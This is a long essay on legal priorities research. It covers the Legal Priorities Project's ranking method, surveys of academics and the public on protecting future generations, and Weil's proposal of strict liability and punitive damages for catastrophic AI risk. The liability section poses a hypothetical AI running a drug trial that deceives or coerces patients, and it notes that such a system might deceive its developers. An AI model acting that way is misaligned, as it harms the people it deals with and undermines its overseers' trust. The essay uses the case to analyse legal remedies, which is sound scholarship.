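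The essay also points out that the formula fails for a problem nobody has worked on, because any increase from zero is proportionally infinite. This could well happen with new legal questions. 80,000 Hours avoids this failure by assuming that someone is spending at least $1 million on a problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. That assumption is reasonable for a global problem such as malaria but poor for a single point of administrative law.

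Another objection in the essay, that some problems yield almost no benefit until someone completes the last step, applies especially well to law. Suppose AI companies challenge a disclosure statute on four constitutional grounds. Research that defeats three of the challenges does not save the statute if a court strikes it down on the fourth. Each part of the research has some value when averaged over the whole project, but "share of the problem solved" is a poor measure of progress in such cases. Early work is also not clearly worth more than late work, since the statute needs all of it.

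Returns can even rise for a time, so a later article on a question could do more good than the first. The essay notes that some fields need a lot of groundwork before anyone can tell which projects are promising. A judge may also be more willing to accept an argument that several scholars have developed and criticized than one that appears in a single article by an unknown author.

A question can also stop being neglected while a researcher is still writing about it. In the example, if the number of people working on information powers rose from 10 to 100 and nothing else changed, the value of an extra hour would fall from $2,500 to $250, and copyright would rank higher. An article that takes a year to write and another to publish may appear after this has happened.

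The three factors can conflict, as they did when the project turned to AI in 2023, just as AI was becoming much less neglected. The choice may still have been consistent, since the project now thought the subject both more important and more tractable. But neglectedness cannot have been the main reason for it, and a critic could fairly ask whether any change in the three factors would have counted against AI.

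### Whether the method requires longtermism

The importance score depends on whose welfare counts. 80,000 Hours says it takes a longtermist perspective, and its scoring table gives the same score to cutting the risk of extinction by 1% and to saving a billion years of healthy life each year. The organization describes these exchange rates as extremely uncertain and very sensitive to value judgments.

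A longtermist might think the catastrophe in the example would be 1,000 times worse than its immediate cost of $10 trillion, because it could prevent many future lives. The information question would then rank above copyright if the probability of catastrophe exceeded 1 in 500,000. For someone who counts only the immediate cost, the probability would have to exceed 1 in 500. Longtermism therefore makes the ranking much less sensitive to the probability of catastrophe, which a skeptic would find suspiciously convenient.

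Winter replied in the Hear This Idea interview that prioritizing does not itself require longtermism, and that legal scholars could rank questions by other values as long as they were explicit about their method, reasons and assumptions.

This is a good defense of the method. A scholar who cares only about people alive today could use the formula and might still choose information powers, as the first version of the example shows. Another could put animals or the victims of wrongful convictions first. The reply defends the agenda's actual list less well, because the list depends on particular views about future people and the probability of disaster. Stating those views lets readers challenge them but doesn't make them more likely to be true.

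Assumptions are also harder to keep in view once research becomes policy advice. The Legal Priorities Project report on 2022 distinguished between finding which laws were best from a longtermist perspective and finding the strongest argument for them in practice. On the second point, it cited work by Thornley and Shulman, who think advocates should rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which gives less weight to benefits the later they arrive. Offering officials reasons they can accept is not dishonest, but a reader who sees only the policy paper will not learn why its author chose the subject. Winter's standard of explicitness seems to require that someone state the reason.

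### Other ways of choosing

Law professors who follow their curiosity still have to meet standards that overlap with ITN. According to *Making the Implicit Quality Standards and Performance Expectations for Traditional Legal Scholarship*, a good research question is original, which resembles neglectedness, and significant, which resembles importance. But a scholar can meet these standards without comparing the question with any other or saying how much the answer would matter to anyone outside the field.

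Curiosity has two advantages that a ranking can miss, and the first is motivation and skill. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, so it adds a separate score for how well a problem suits a person. The two questions in the example differed only by a factor of five, so even by the standards of effective altruism, a brilliant copyright scholar who finds administrative law tedious should probably stay with copyright.

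Legal ideas can also turn out to be useful in ways that nobody expected. Reinstein and Dylan R. trace the right to privacy from an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis to *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the 1965 case in which the Supreme Court held that states could not ban married couples from using contraception. A scoring system in 1890 would probably not have given the article credit for this. But many other articles from 1890 had no such effect, and a donor with limited money cannot fund every article in the hope that one will.

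Practicing lawyers work on the questions that clients bring them. This partly solves the tractability problem, because the client intends to use the answer. It also directs research towards people who can pay, which excludes future generations. A charity can partly make up for this by acting as the client. In 2023, the Legal Priorities Project considered acting as the provider instead, by offering consultancy-type research to organizations that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Academics may also leave a gap. A law professor told Reinstein at an effective altruism conference that scholars write case analysis and theory but neglect the practical work in between.

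The state gives British law schools a third kind of incentive. Since the mid-1980s the government has sponsored regular assessments of university research, which affect how much public money each university receives. *Legal research and the public good* draws on Conaghan's experience as chair of the 2021 law panel, which read nearly 6,000 publications and 244 case studies of impact outside universities. Published work fell from 70% of the score in 2008 to 60% in 2021, after the assessment began to reward such impact.

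The British system rewards effects that have already happened, whereas ITN is used to predict them. It also does not rank problems. A study that helps a business can count as having impact, and the panel need not ask whether the business serves the public good. Even so, Conaghan found that many of the scholars she read wrote about climate change, human rights and the needs of vulnerable groups. But she thinks the assessments have probably helped to erode researchers' independence.

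She also doubts that "public good" has a settled meaning. In an unequal society, people's interests conflict, and law often promotes some at the expense of others. This is a problem for ITN too, because the importance score adds everyone's gains and losses into a single quantity called "good done". A rule that forced AI developers to disclose their safety tests might protect the public and harm shareholders, and the formula provides no independent way to weigh the two.

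One way to test whether a ranking has picked good questions would be to ask independent experts to judge the resulting research. The Unjournal, which pays specialists to write public evaluations of research, mostly in economics, proposed doing this for law in December 2024, with payments of about $450 per evaluator. An assistant professor of law advised that scholars "would have to be convinced that anyone cares" before they took part, and suggested persuading leading law journals to use the evaluations.

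The plan stalled because it needed a senior or mid-career legal scholar to help lead it. The Unjournal's *Curating and evaluating high impact legal research*, an update from June 2026, says the organization was still looking for one. It had built a prototype that uses AI to search for legal papers and score them. As The Unjournal's *Legal Scholarship Candidates* (2026) explains, the tool considers whether a paper:

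- addresses a subject such as AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare or the rule of law
- could influence courts, regulators, policymakers or advocacy groups
- advances legal reasoning or the design of institutions
- makes specific claims that an expert could assess

A high score means that an expert evaluation would be especially useful, not that the paper is good. The Unjournal had not yet checked the AI's scores against human decisions about which papers to evaluate. The tool also searches specifically for papers on AI liability, compute governance and law-following AI, three of the main subjects that LawAI and its allies write about. Even with a senior scholar in charge, the tool would therefore be better at finding strong and weak papers on the questions longtermists already list than at showing whether they had left out an important one.

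## Asking law professors about future generations

The Legal Priorities Project's ranking of legal questions depended on its founders' belief that the law should protect people who will live long after us. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed legal academics to find out how many other lawyers agreed. They released the results in August 2021 as the project's first working paper, *Protecting Future Generations: A Global Survey of Legal Academics*.

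*Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, an essay by Martínez and Winter (2022) for Verfassungsblog, reports on a survey of more than 500 academics from leading universities around the English-speaking world. Calling the survey "global" overstates its reach, because the sample left out countries that teach law in other languages, including most of Europe and Latin America. The essay doesn't give the number of people invited or the response rate.

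Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of each of several groups, and then how much it should. "Welfare" covered rights, interests and well-being. The groups included people living now, within the next 25 years, 25 to 100 years from now, and more than 100 years from now, as well as animals, the environment, AI and people outside the country's jurisdiction.

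The professors thought that the law protects people less the further in the future they live. The protection they wanted also fell with time, but much less steeply, so the gap between actual and desired protection grew with each period. As Winter told Hear This Idea, they rated the current protection of people living more than 100 years from now at roughly a third of what it should be. They wanted these people to have about as much protection as they thought people living today already receive, but they wanted more than that for people living today.

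### Which areas of law could help

The survey also asked whether there are feasible, predictable legal mechanisms for influencing the long-term future. For a future at least 100 years away, 74.5% agreed that there are. For at least 1,000 years, 40.9% agreed, which was still more than disagreed. Respondents then answered the same question for particular areas of law. The Environmental Law Institute, an American research organization, reprinted a review of the survey that gives the share who agreed at least somewhat:

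| Area of law | 100 years or more | 1,000 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 86% | 55% |
| Constitutional | 82% | 43% |
| Property | 78% | 44% |
| International | 77% | 47% |
| *Law as a whole* | *74.5%* | *40.9%* |
| Tort | 73% | 33% |
| Administrative | 72% | 37% |
| Contract | 64% | 33% |
| Criminal | 63% | 32% |

Environmental law scored higher than law as a whole, which Winter called one of the funniest results. Environmental law is part of law, so anyone who thinks it contains a suitable mechanism should think that law does too. If the same people answered both questions, about one in nine must have agreed about environmental law but not about law in general. Constitutional, property and international law also scored higher than law as a whole.

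Martínez and Winter suspect the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed possibility to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Someone might rate "an earthquake causes a flood in California" as more likely than "there is a flood in California", because the earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine. "Environmental law" may similarly bring to mind a specific way of helping future people. Many lawyers already connect environmental law with future generations. About a third of the world's constitutions mention future generations, and 62% of those do so alongside environmental protection, according to research that Martínez and Winter cite.

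A simpler explanation is that respondents read the general question as asking about a typical area of law, which would not be a logical mistake. The eight areas average 74.4% for the first period and 40.5% for the second, almost exactly the scores for law as a whole. If the conjunction fallacy is the right explanation, the headline figure of 74.5% is less reliable, because answers depended partly on whether an example came to mind.

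AI scored low when respondents answered the same question about specific problems. 84% thought the law had feasible, predictable ways to influence the long-term future with regard to climate change, and 56% thought so for AI. AI also scored below animal welfare (78%), space governance and global poverty (74% each), nuclear war (66%) and synthetic biology (65%). Winter's explanation was that people know much more about how to limit climate change than about how to align AI.

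The question was about what the law can do, so it measured something close to tractability. A professor who considered AI the greatest danger might still have doubted that lawyers could reliably reduce it. The survey also took place more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few law professors had much reason to think about advanced AI. Even so, a donor reading the results in 2021 would have found little support for the project's later decision to concentrate on AI.

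### How far to trust the answers

Without a response rate, it is hard to know whether the 500 respondents were typical of their colleagues. Professors who already care about future generations may have been more willing to answer a survey about them. Suppose, for illustration, that the researchers invited 5,000 professors and that half of the 4,500 who didn't respond would have agreed that law can influence the long-term future. The figure for all 5,000 would then be about 52% instead of 74.5%.

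Martínez and Winter found similar answers among liberals and conservatives, men and women, and people of different ages, countries and legal training. Having too many liberals in the sample, for example, would therefore not have changed the result much. But the similar answers do not rule out the possibility that people interested in the subject were more likely to reply, whatever their politics.

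The wording of the two rating questions was not obviously leading. It did not mention longtermism or extinction, and it was the same for every group. People who are asked how much the law protects someone, and then how much it should, may be more likely to report a gap, but this would not explain why the gap was larger for some groups than for others.

A bigger problem is that respondents could give every group 100 without deciding who would pay for the extra protection. A legislature that protects people in the 22nd century may have to raise taxes or forbid something profitable today. The question about mechanisms also asked whether law can *influence* the long-term future, so a respondent could say yes because a constitution might entrench an injustice for centuries.

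The survey is better evidence of what professors approve of than of what they would work on. Professors may sincerely think the law should do more for future people and still prefer to write about other subjects. The project's difficulty in finding senior researchers who knew the subject supports this reading.

The survey is weaker still as evidence of what courts would do. It asked whether existing law gives a reasonable basis for granting various groups standing, the right to bring a case. Of the respondents, 68% thought so for people living up to 100 years from now and 51% for people living later. The review reprinted by the Environmental Law Institute concludes that cases on behalf of future generations might increasingly succeed, but it reports that only a handful of courts have granted future generations standing, among them the supreme courts of the Philippines and Pakistan. A lawyer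 planning such a case would learn more from those judgments than from the survey.

### What the public thinks

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Martínez and Winter put similar questions to the American public. They recruited 1,069 adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, using its option for a representative sample, and dropped eight who failed a simple multiplication question. The study was mainly about AI that can feel pleasure and pain, but two of the nine groups it asked about were future people.

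Participants gave the same two ratings as the professors. They also said whether each group includes at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and whether it should have the right to sue in at least some cases. The first two columns of figures show average ratings, and the last two show the share of participants who accepted or leaned towards each idea.

| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Includes persons | Should be able to sue |
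|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| People up to 100 years from now | 34 | 70 | 64% | 44% |
| People outside the country | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | 75% | 82% |
| People more than 100 years from now | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

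Americans wanted the law to protect people of the far future about two and a half times as much as they thought it did, close to the professors' answer. But they wanted more protection for every group except corporations, and they ranked people of the far future seventh of the nine groups, below animals and labor unions.

Martínez and Winter write in their essay that the gap between current and desired protection was larger for the far future than for any other group. In the public's ratings, this is true only if the gap is measured as a ratio. In points, the gap was 38 for the far future and 44 for the environment. The ratio is largest for the far future partly because its current protection is rated so low.

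The public was also reluctant to let future people use the courts. Only 41% of participants supported a right to sue for people living more than 100 years from now, a result the essay leaves out. More participants, 62%, thought this group included "persons", but they may not have meant persons in the legal sense. A third of participants thought sentient AI included persons, compared with just over 6% of American law professors when Martínez and Tobia (2023) asked them a similar question about artificially intelligent beings. Martínez and Winter think lawyers and the public probably understand "person" differently.

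*Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) extended the research to ten countries, with 2,938 participants from Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants again widely supported more legal protection for future people. Unlike the majority of the earlier American sample, they also supported legal standing for at least some future people. In some lawmaking scenarios, they put the interests of future people ahead of those of people alive today. This finding is stronger evidence than the ratings because participants had to choose between the two groups.

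### Testing a term before it becomes law

These studies belong to experimental jurisprudence, which uses surveys and experiments to study questions about law. One branch studies how people understand legal texts. Judges often give a word in a statute its ordinary meaning, especially if they are textualists, who look to the text of a law instead of its makers' intentions. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes research in which scholars survey ordinary people to check whether judges got that meaning right in actual cases.

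Martínez and Winter proposed studying how ordinary people understand a term before legislators put it in a law, and chose "existential risk" as a test case. The Legal Priorities Project calls this method "ex ante ordinary meaning analysis". For example, a statute might require an agency to prepare for existential risks. If most people would apply the term to a deep recession, a judge might too, and the agency could spend its budget preparing for recessions. Legislators who knew this in advance could list examples in the statute or set a minimum level of harm. If people instead assumed that an existential risk had to be likely, the statute could expressly include improbable disasters.

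This is a practical use of surveys, since a legislator can change a definition in response to the results. But the researchers would have to show people the term inside a statute. Across five studies with 4,365 participants, *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023) found that ordinary readers pay careful attention to the kind of text they are reading, so they may understand "existential risk" differently in a law than in a newspaper.

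### Why the project ran the surveys, and why it stopped

Longtermists writing about legal longtermism, the view that law ought to protect the far future, had generally assumed that others would find it strange and need persuading. Martínez and Winter wanted to correct that assumption. If most people already accept the principle, its supporters can spend less time defending it and more time drafting laws. The Verfassungsblog essay concludes that legal longtermism is common sense and even "a democratic mandate". *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter, 2023) adds that the findings bear on whether legal longtermism is valid as a theory of law.

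The surveys show wide agreement only that the law should do more for people in the far future than it does now. The public ranked the far future below labor unions, which is not an endorsement of making it a key priority. Martínez and Winter acknowledge in their study of the American public that scholars disagree about how much lay opinion should guide the law. Anyone who argues on democratic grounds that it should would have to count the public's reluctance to let future people sue as well as its wish to protect them.

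By the end of 2022, several general US law reviews had accepted the survey of professors, although the ten-country study still cited it as a working paper in 2025. Acceptance by student editors is weak evidence of how specialists in survey methods would judge it. The closest thing to a replication is the ten-country study, which the same two researchers carried out with members of the public instead of professors.

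Outside commentators have mostly repeated the findings. The review reprinted by the Environmental Law Institute used them to argue for climate litigation, and a journal editorial, *Should Robots Have Standing?*, summarized the American results on AI without criticizing them. A pseudonymous reader of the Verfassungsblog essay was more skeptical, arguing that nobody can predict a law's distant effects well enough to define what would violate a duty to the future, and that legislators are therefore left writing mission statements such as Article 20a of the German constitution. Winter, by contrast, had listed Germany's constitution among those that probably protect future generations best in practice.

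In its 2023 plans, the Legal Priorities Project cut back on what it called "field-building inspired research", such as its surveys of law professors. The surveys were mainly meant to make protecting future generations a respectable subject, so that more scholars would take it up. But new scholars need time to train and publish, and the project now thought less time remained before transformative AI. It kept its planned experiment with judges, which would test how they decide cases instead of what professors say they favor.

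## Liability for catastrophic harm: Gabriel Weil's proposal and its rivals

In the Legal Priorities Project's survey, 73% of law professors agreed that tort law could feasibly influence the future a century or more ahead. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and a senior fellow at LawAI, has proposed one way it might do so. He wants AI developers sued over fairly small accidents to pay for the much larger disasters they risked. Open Philanthropy gave a small grant for his research, and some of his critics also have ties to the same circle of donors.

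### How tort law treats harm from an AI system

One of Weil's examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and they fall ill. These patients could sue the developer under negligence, products liability or strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

In negligence, she would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached that duty by leaving out a reasonable precaution, that the breach caused her illness, and that she suffered a loss for which the law awards damages. Duty is usually easy to establish when someone suffers a physical injury, but breach is harder. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil compared the breach inquiry to a case about a driver who hits a pedestrian.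 The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have been enough.

The patient could therefore complain that the developer skipped a test that its competitors run, but not that it should never have built the system. If nobody knows how to make such systems safe, she may be unable to name a precaution the developer failed to take. Official standards would help her, because ignoring them is evidence of negligence, and breaking a binding safety rule usually establishes it.

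Causation may be less of a problem. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disputes the common view that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules. According to the Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch draws a comparison with medical malpractice, where courts already have to decide whether a patient would have fallen ill anyway.

Products liability depends on a defect in the product. As *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains, there are three kinds:

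- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own specification, and the maker is liable for it however careful it was.
- A design defect exists, in the version of the test that Weil describes, if a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.
- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings.

Weil expects most serious AI failures to be design defects. An injured patient would then have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, much as she would in a negligence case. Herbosch thinks flawed training data could count as a manufacturing defect. If courts agreed, a patient harmed by bad data would not need to show that anyone had been careless.

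She would also need to show that the AI system is a product. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that products liability generally covers commercial sellers and that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities doesn't require carelessness or a defect. Weil's magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a dynamite blast that throws rubble at a passer-by and a pet tiger that bites off a neighbor's hand. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A judge, not a jury, decides whether it does. Weil thinks that training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals should qualify, but he doesn't expect judges to agree until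 they know more about AI risk. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also considers it unlikely that courts will impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

### Why ordinary damages deter too little

Damages normally compensate victims for what they lost. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even one no regulator has thought of. Weil regards this as the main advantage of liability, because developers know more about their systems than Congress does.

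The incentive fails if the developer will never have to pay. Weil gives the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations, so the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. The expected harm exceeds the expected gain, but liability wouldn't deter the company because nobody would be left to sue it.

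Compensation fails in disasters far smaller than extinction. Weil told AXRP that liability insurance policies tend to max out at around $10 billion. At the agencies' figure, that would cover about 1,000 deaths, while an accident that killed a million people would cause losses of $10 trillion. The developer would go bankrupt, and most of the victims' families would receive little or nothing. A company that knows this has no financial reason to treat such an accident as worse than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

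### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, first released in January 2024, Weil proposes combining three changes to the law. The Oregon Law Review is due to publish the article in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Compulsory insurance would give a say to someone more cautious than the developer, since a company could release a dangerous system only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the company could afford. The insurance requirement matters most for developers whose leaders don't believe in catastrophic risk, because the threat of a lawsuit will not deter someone who is sure the accident won't happen.

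The third change concerns punitive damages, which are money awarded beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. Weil would use them to charge developers for what he calls uninsurable risk, meaning harm too large for any lawsuit to compensate. When a system causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse, the victims would receive their ordinary damages plus a share of the harm that the developer had risked. In a post for AI safety researchers, Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each victim's share as:

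S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the uninsurable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct, or its probability times its size.
- CP is this victim's ordinary damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct.
- EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If they halve the expected injury and halve the risk, EP is 1. If they halve the injury but reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
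- EA is the average of the same measure across all the compensable harm.

The elasticities, EP and EA, make punitive damages larger for accidents that resemble the catastrophe. A system that deceives patients to finish its task might deceive its developers about something more important, and training that prevents the first could help prevent the second. If the same system gave a patient the wrong dose because of a misprint in a table, correcting the table would not reduce the risk of extinction, so EP and the punitive damages would be close to zero.

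### What the awards would look like

Suppose the system in the drug trial also carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people, so that N is $80 billion. Before its release, there was a 10% chance of an accident like the one that happened, in which 200 patients each lost $1 million. CT is then 10% of $200 million, or $20 million. If the elasticities are equal, they cancel out, and each patient would receive $80 billion × $1 million ÷ $20 million, or $4 billion. The 200 patients would receive $800 billion in total.

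The total is ten times the expected loss because nine times out of ten there is no such accident and the developer pays nothing. Weil suggests a shortcut that doesn't account for this. He thinks courts could base CT on the harm the system has already done, since its owner will presumably withdraw it after the accident. CT would then be $200 million and the total award $80 billion. The developer would face a 10% chance of paying $80 billion, or $8 billion on average, for an expected loss of $80 billion. To set the right award, a court would have to estimate the probability of the accident as well as that of the catastrophe.

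Even if the court gets it right, the developer may be unable to pay. The next table assumes that the developer can raise at most $200 billion from its assets and insurance and that the chance of a warning accident is always 10%.

| Chance of extinction | Expected loss (N) | Award needed | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $8 billion | $800 million |
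| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion | $80 billion | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $800 billion | $20 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $80 trillion | $20 billion |

The developer's expected payment stops rising once the chance of extinction passes 1 in 4 million. Above that level, the threat of punitive damages gives the developer no reason to choose a safer system over one that is 100 times as dangerous. These figures count only people alive today. If a longtermist also counted future generations, the awards would become unpayable at much lower probabilities.

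The limit also weakens the protection the elasticities are supposed to provide. A developer might train its system to avoid embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. If this cut the chance of a warning accident from 10% to 1%, the award needed would rise from $800 billion to $8 trillion. But the developer could still pay only $200 billion, so its expected payment would fall from $20 billion to $2 billion.

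In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarizes his paper, and in his replies to readers, Weil accepts that his scheme would not work well if developers expected few warning accidents. These accidents do not need to be common, and in principle none has to occur, as long as developers believe that one probably would occur before the catastrophe.

Weil's other answer is compulsory insurance, but that is limited too. He assumes that the uninsurable range begins at $1 trillion, which is 100 times as much as he thinks insurers currently offer. He would start with a lower threshold and let developers prove that they could buy more cover. If a regulator required $800 billion of insurance and nobody would sell it, the requirement would effectively ban the system. Weil might accept this, since he wants a company that sees a one-in-a-million risk of extinction to wait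 for better safety tools, but legislators who had chosen insurance as a flexible alternative to licensing might not. Some states, including California and New York, generally forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, so a statute would need to change that rule.

### Whether a court could make the award

Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil would allow them even against a developer that had taken reasonable care, because compensation can be too small to deter regardless of the defendant's state of mind. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument in the 1990s, and judges did not adopt it. Weil told AXRP that nobody should count on judges to adopt his proposal. Judges could not easily drop the recklessness requirement for AI alone, but a state legislature could do so in a single statute.

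The US Constitution is a more serious obstacle, because a state legislature cannot change it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards would satisfy due process if they exceeded compensation by more than a single-digit ratio. The ratio in the drug-trial example is 4,000 to 1. At nine to one, the 200 patients would receive $9 million each in punitive damages, or $1.8 billion in total, which is less than a quarter of 1% of the award needed.

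Another difficulty is *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), which held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Almost all of N is potential harm to such people. Weil thinks a statute might satisfy due process by giving developers advance notice of what they could owe. Developers could also contest the estimate of N at trial. But the Supreme Court would still have to accept that 200 patients can collect damages for a danger to 8 billion people. A legislature could avoid part of the problem by charging developers a fee for the risk and paying it into a public fund, though this would be closer to a tax than to tort law.

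### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

A jury would have to decide how much risk a reasonable developer would have seen when it released the system, and could not simply reason back from the accident that came later. Weil suggests that specialists list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and test it for each one. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system is able to do it, the chance that it would do it if able, and the harm that would follow. They would multiply these three estimates, then add up the results for all the ways on the list. The total would be a minimum for N, because the specialists may have missed something.

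Evaluators can measure some capabilities reasonably well, but it is much harder to measure the chance that a system would use them against everyone. Experts hired by the two sides could disagree enormously. If one told the jury that the risk of extinction was 1 in 10,000 and the other said 1 in a billion, the award in the drug-trial example could range from $800 million to $80 trillion.

Weil is not very worried about mistakes in individual awards, since they do not matter if the average is about right. But the average payment will be right only if developers can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. A company worth $200 billion would pay a mistaken award of $1 billion in full but only part of a mistaken award of $10 trillion, so random errors make the average payment too low.

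He also replies, in an article on LawAI's website, that every program to reduce AI risk, including regulation and philanthropy, relies on some estimate of the risk's size. This is true, but they do not all need the same precision. A regulator can require a cheap safety test without deciding whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, whereas the jury's award would differ by a factor of 100 between those two estimates.

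Robin Hanson, an economist, earlier suggested a fixed formula that would raise damages for each warning sign on a list that the accident matched. A checklist would be easier for a jury to use. Weil objects that it weights every sign equally and would not reliably track the risk, though he would welcome a simple formula that did.

### Open models

Strict liability would probably affect open models more than closed ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone run and modify it, and cannot monitor most users or withdraw the model after a first accident. Copies could go on doing harm for years, which undermines Weil's shortcut for estimating CT. The developer also earns little or nothing from most copies, so it has less income to pay for insurance.

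In a statement to the US Senate, the Legal Priorities Project recommended strict liability for malicious uses of stolen models and models with open weights. This would discourage reckless releases, but also useful ones. Suppose an open model saves hospitals $1 billion by helping them find flaws in their software, and helps criminals do $100 million of damage. The release is worthwhile for society, but a developer that earns $10 million from it and has to pay for all the damage would keep the model private.

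The example illustrates an objection Ramakrishnan makes to strict liability in general. Developers capture only part of the benefit their models bring to others, so making them pay for all the harm can suppress systems that do more good than harm. Weil can reply that the users who benefit could pay more for the model. They often could if the company sold access, but a company can't easily charge for a model that anyone can copy.

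Lawsuits over open models would also involve more companies, since one might train the model, another adapt it and a third sell it. Weil would let a victim sue all three if each had engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity. In most states the victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them, which would then have to recover the others' shares. Victims would therefore tend to pursue the richest company, even if a smaller one had removed the safeguards.

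### The case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who once worked for the FTX Future Fund, thinks negligence is the best basis for AI liability, although he wants courts to improve it. Negligence applies to every activity that carries a foreseeable risk of injury, including open releases, stolen models and systems that a company uses only internally, but products liability may not apply where nobody has sold anything. Under negligence, a jury can also weigh a model's benefits against its dangers.

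Ramakrishnan acknowledges two weaknesses in negligence law. The first is that it recognizes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a consumer who loses money because a carelessly built sales agent defrauds her may have no claim against anyone. He would extend the duty so that developers must take care not to release agents that do what would be a tort or a crime if a person did it. The second is that proving carelessness is expensive. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer a breach of duty from its behavior alone.

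This second reform would give victims much of what Weil hopes to achieve with strict liability. It would help less if the developer had followed the best known practice and the system was still dangerous. It also would not solve the problem of a catastrophe that nobody survives, because compensation is the same under negligence as under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan's strongest argument against relying on tort law is that the fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from researching catastrophic risks and publishing what they find, at a time when the public depends on them to discover those risks. A company that tests its model for such dangers creates documents that a victim's lawyer can later show to a jury. Weil's formula could make the problem worse, since N depends partly on what the developer knew. N also depends on what the developer should have known, so ignorance would not be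 a complete defense, but if nobody ran a test, a victim would find it hard to prove what it would have shown.

For this reason, Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts urgently need the power to check developers' work in advance. He had earlier argued, with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), though he would accept some regulation if the statute made clear that it didn't displace lawsuits. He also concedes, in *The limits of liability* (2024), that liability alone will not provide public goods such as safety research, because the company that pays for the research bears the whole cost while every other company can use the results.

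Other scholars have refined negligence or mixed it with other rules. In 2024 Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey wrote a guide for RAND, a research organization, on how existing US tort law applies to large-scale AI harm, and barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024) reprints its summary. Bryan Choi, a law professor, prefers negligence because it focuses on the conduct of the people who build AI. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*, he asks whether courts should treat developers as ordinary employees or as professionals. Courts judge doctors by the standards of their profession, but AI development has few settled standards. Catherine Sharkey has proposed a products liability framework for AI. She and Kenneth Abraham now argue that negligence should apply to some harms, products liability or strict liability to others, and no liability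 to the rest.

### Who should bear the cost

Geistfeld (2026), an insurance scholar, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave people worse off even if it made AI somewhat safer. Most people already have some cover for illness and injury through health and other policies. If developers also had to insure against the same losses, they would pass the premiums on to the public, who would then be paying for overlapping cover. This objection is strongest for everyday injuries and weaker for a disaster that kills a million people, because the victims' own insurers could not cover all the losses either.

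LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), which Weil co-wrote, is more selective than his original proposal. It recommends strict liability for only some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and wider punitive damages for catastrophic risks. The rules could be lighter for technologies that prove safer than what they replace, as self-driving cars might.

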